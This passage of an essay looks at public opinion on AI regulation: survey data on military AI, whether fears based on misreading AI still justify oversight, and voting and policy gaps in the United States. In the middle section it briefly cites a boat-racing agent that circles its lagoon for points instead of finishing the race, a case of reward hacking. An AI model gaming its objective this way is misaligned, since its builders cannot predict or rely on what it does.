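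Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people who rated AI as riskier also supported military AI more. People who think AI is powerful and expect other countries to build military AI may conclude that their own country needs it. Or a high risk rating may just mean that someone considers AI important. A third possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order supported military AI more (0.10), when the researchers had predicted they would support it less. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people with more trust in major powers did not support military AI more.

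The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, though its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Among people with otherwise similar attitudes, those who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive even of this weapon.

A person can support both military AI and regulation, for example by wanting an army to use AI under strict rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants preferred safety to innovation as much in warfare as in the workplace. But a politician who responds to fear of AI by spending more on military AI could be giving some frightened voters what they want.

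### Whether demand based on a mistake can be reasonable

A layperson might watch the boat circling in its lagoon, decide that it has a mind of its own and conclude that the government should require independent tests of AI systems. That conclusion might be right even though the reasoning is poor.

A shorter argument for oversight is that if the builders of a system can't predict what it will do, somebody should test it before anyone relies on it for something important. The people who trained the boat did not expect it to abandon the race. This argument doesn't depend on minds or general intelligence, so a layperson who learned how the scoring worked would have to give up the belief that the boat was cunning, but could still demand testing.

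If misunderstanding were the main source of the demand, we would also expect people who know more about AI to want less regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the roughly 3,300 people who correctly answered all three factual questions about AI were more likely than the others to agree that AI requires regulation, and they preferred safety over innovation about as strongly. The test was short, and none of its questions was about how optimisers work. But the AI experts in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey wanted more control and regulation about as often as the public did.

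A mistaken estimate of the danger may not matter if the precaution is cheap. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one observer correctly estimated a 22% chance that a system had general intelligence, and another wrongly estimated 85%. Suppose that a general system would cause $50 million of damage and that a $1 million safety test would prevent it. The test is worth paying for if the probability is above 2%, so both observers should want it.

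Now suppose the only way to prevent the damage is a delay that costs $40 million, which is worth paying for only if the probability of damage is above 80%. The mistaken observer would support the delay, and the other would rightly oppose it. Mistaken beliefs about AI therefore do more harm when people use them to justify expensive measures.

A possible catastrophe lowers the amount of evidence needed to take a danger seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical" and called for discussion of present risks instead. The paper argues that such dismissals overlook how risk management generally works, and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof before taking a danger seriously. But if the imagined disaster is large enough, the same reasoning could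 justify almost any precaution against almost any danger. Supporters of an expensive measure still have to argue that the danger is likely enough to justify it and that the measure would reduce the danger.

People who misunderstand the danger may also want oversight of the wrong things. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it has a mind will pay attention to chatbots, but might ignore a program like the one that wrongly cut a disabled woman's care in Arkansas, because it doesn't seem alive. Mistakenly seeing a mind in AI can also make people too relaxed, if that mind seems friendly.

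Support based on a mistake can also disappear when people discover the mistake, as funding for ape language research did after Herb Terrace published his findings. The public could likewise lose interest in AI safety if it came to care mainly because of stories like Moltbook's.

A fair test of a demand for oversight is whether people would still have good reason for it once they correctly understood the surprising behaviour. Independent safety standards pass this test easily and also have the clearest public support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported them, while only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. A ban on all advanced AI would need a stronger argument than the boat example provides, though its supporters may well have one.

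### Votes and laws

Few people seem to vote based on their views about AI. In the survey Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two.

These figures also imply that voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely than everyone else to put AI in their top two issues. If 27% thought extinction was likely and 25% thought so without giving AI priority, only about 2% held both views. The other 4% who gave AI priority must have had different reasons. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction and 5% of everyone else, a difference that rounding could account for.

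People may not fully believe what they tell pollsters about extinction, or they may think nothing they do will affect it. They may also see no party worth voting for on this issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

That could change, because American liberals and conservatives are moving apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 61% are now. Among conservatives the share hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If the parties take opposite positions, AI could start to affect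 how people vote, but some people might adopt their party's view without thinking much about AI.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician who proposes a particular regulator can therefore expect much less support than one who only calls for caution.

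Policy in the United States has not followed public opinion closely. Lundgren and Tallberg used their results to estimate the popularity of all eight combinations of aim, rule-maker and level. The most popular was safety-focused international regulation by governments, which they consider close to the European Union's approach. The least popular was innovation-focused national regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this close to the American approach at the time of their survey, but Americans did not favour it either.

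Competition with China is a more likely reason for the gap than a difference in preferences between policymakers and the public. President Trump has cited this competition in opposing a slowdown, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and 67% of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI. Policymakers may have different preferences, since participants with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of these advantages. But these participants also preferred government authorities to technology firms more strongly, so the difference can't explain why a country would leave regulation to firms.

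Voters may care more about AI when it costs them money. Data centres have become a prominent issue in major races for the 2026 midterm elections. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Support for AI safety rules might also fall if pollsters mentioned a price. When Quinnipiac asked about independent standards, the only downside it mentioned was slower AI development, which most Americans want anyway.
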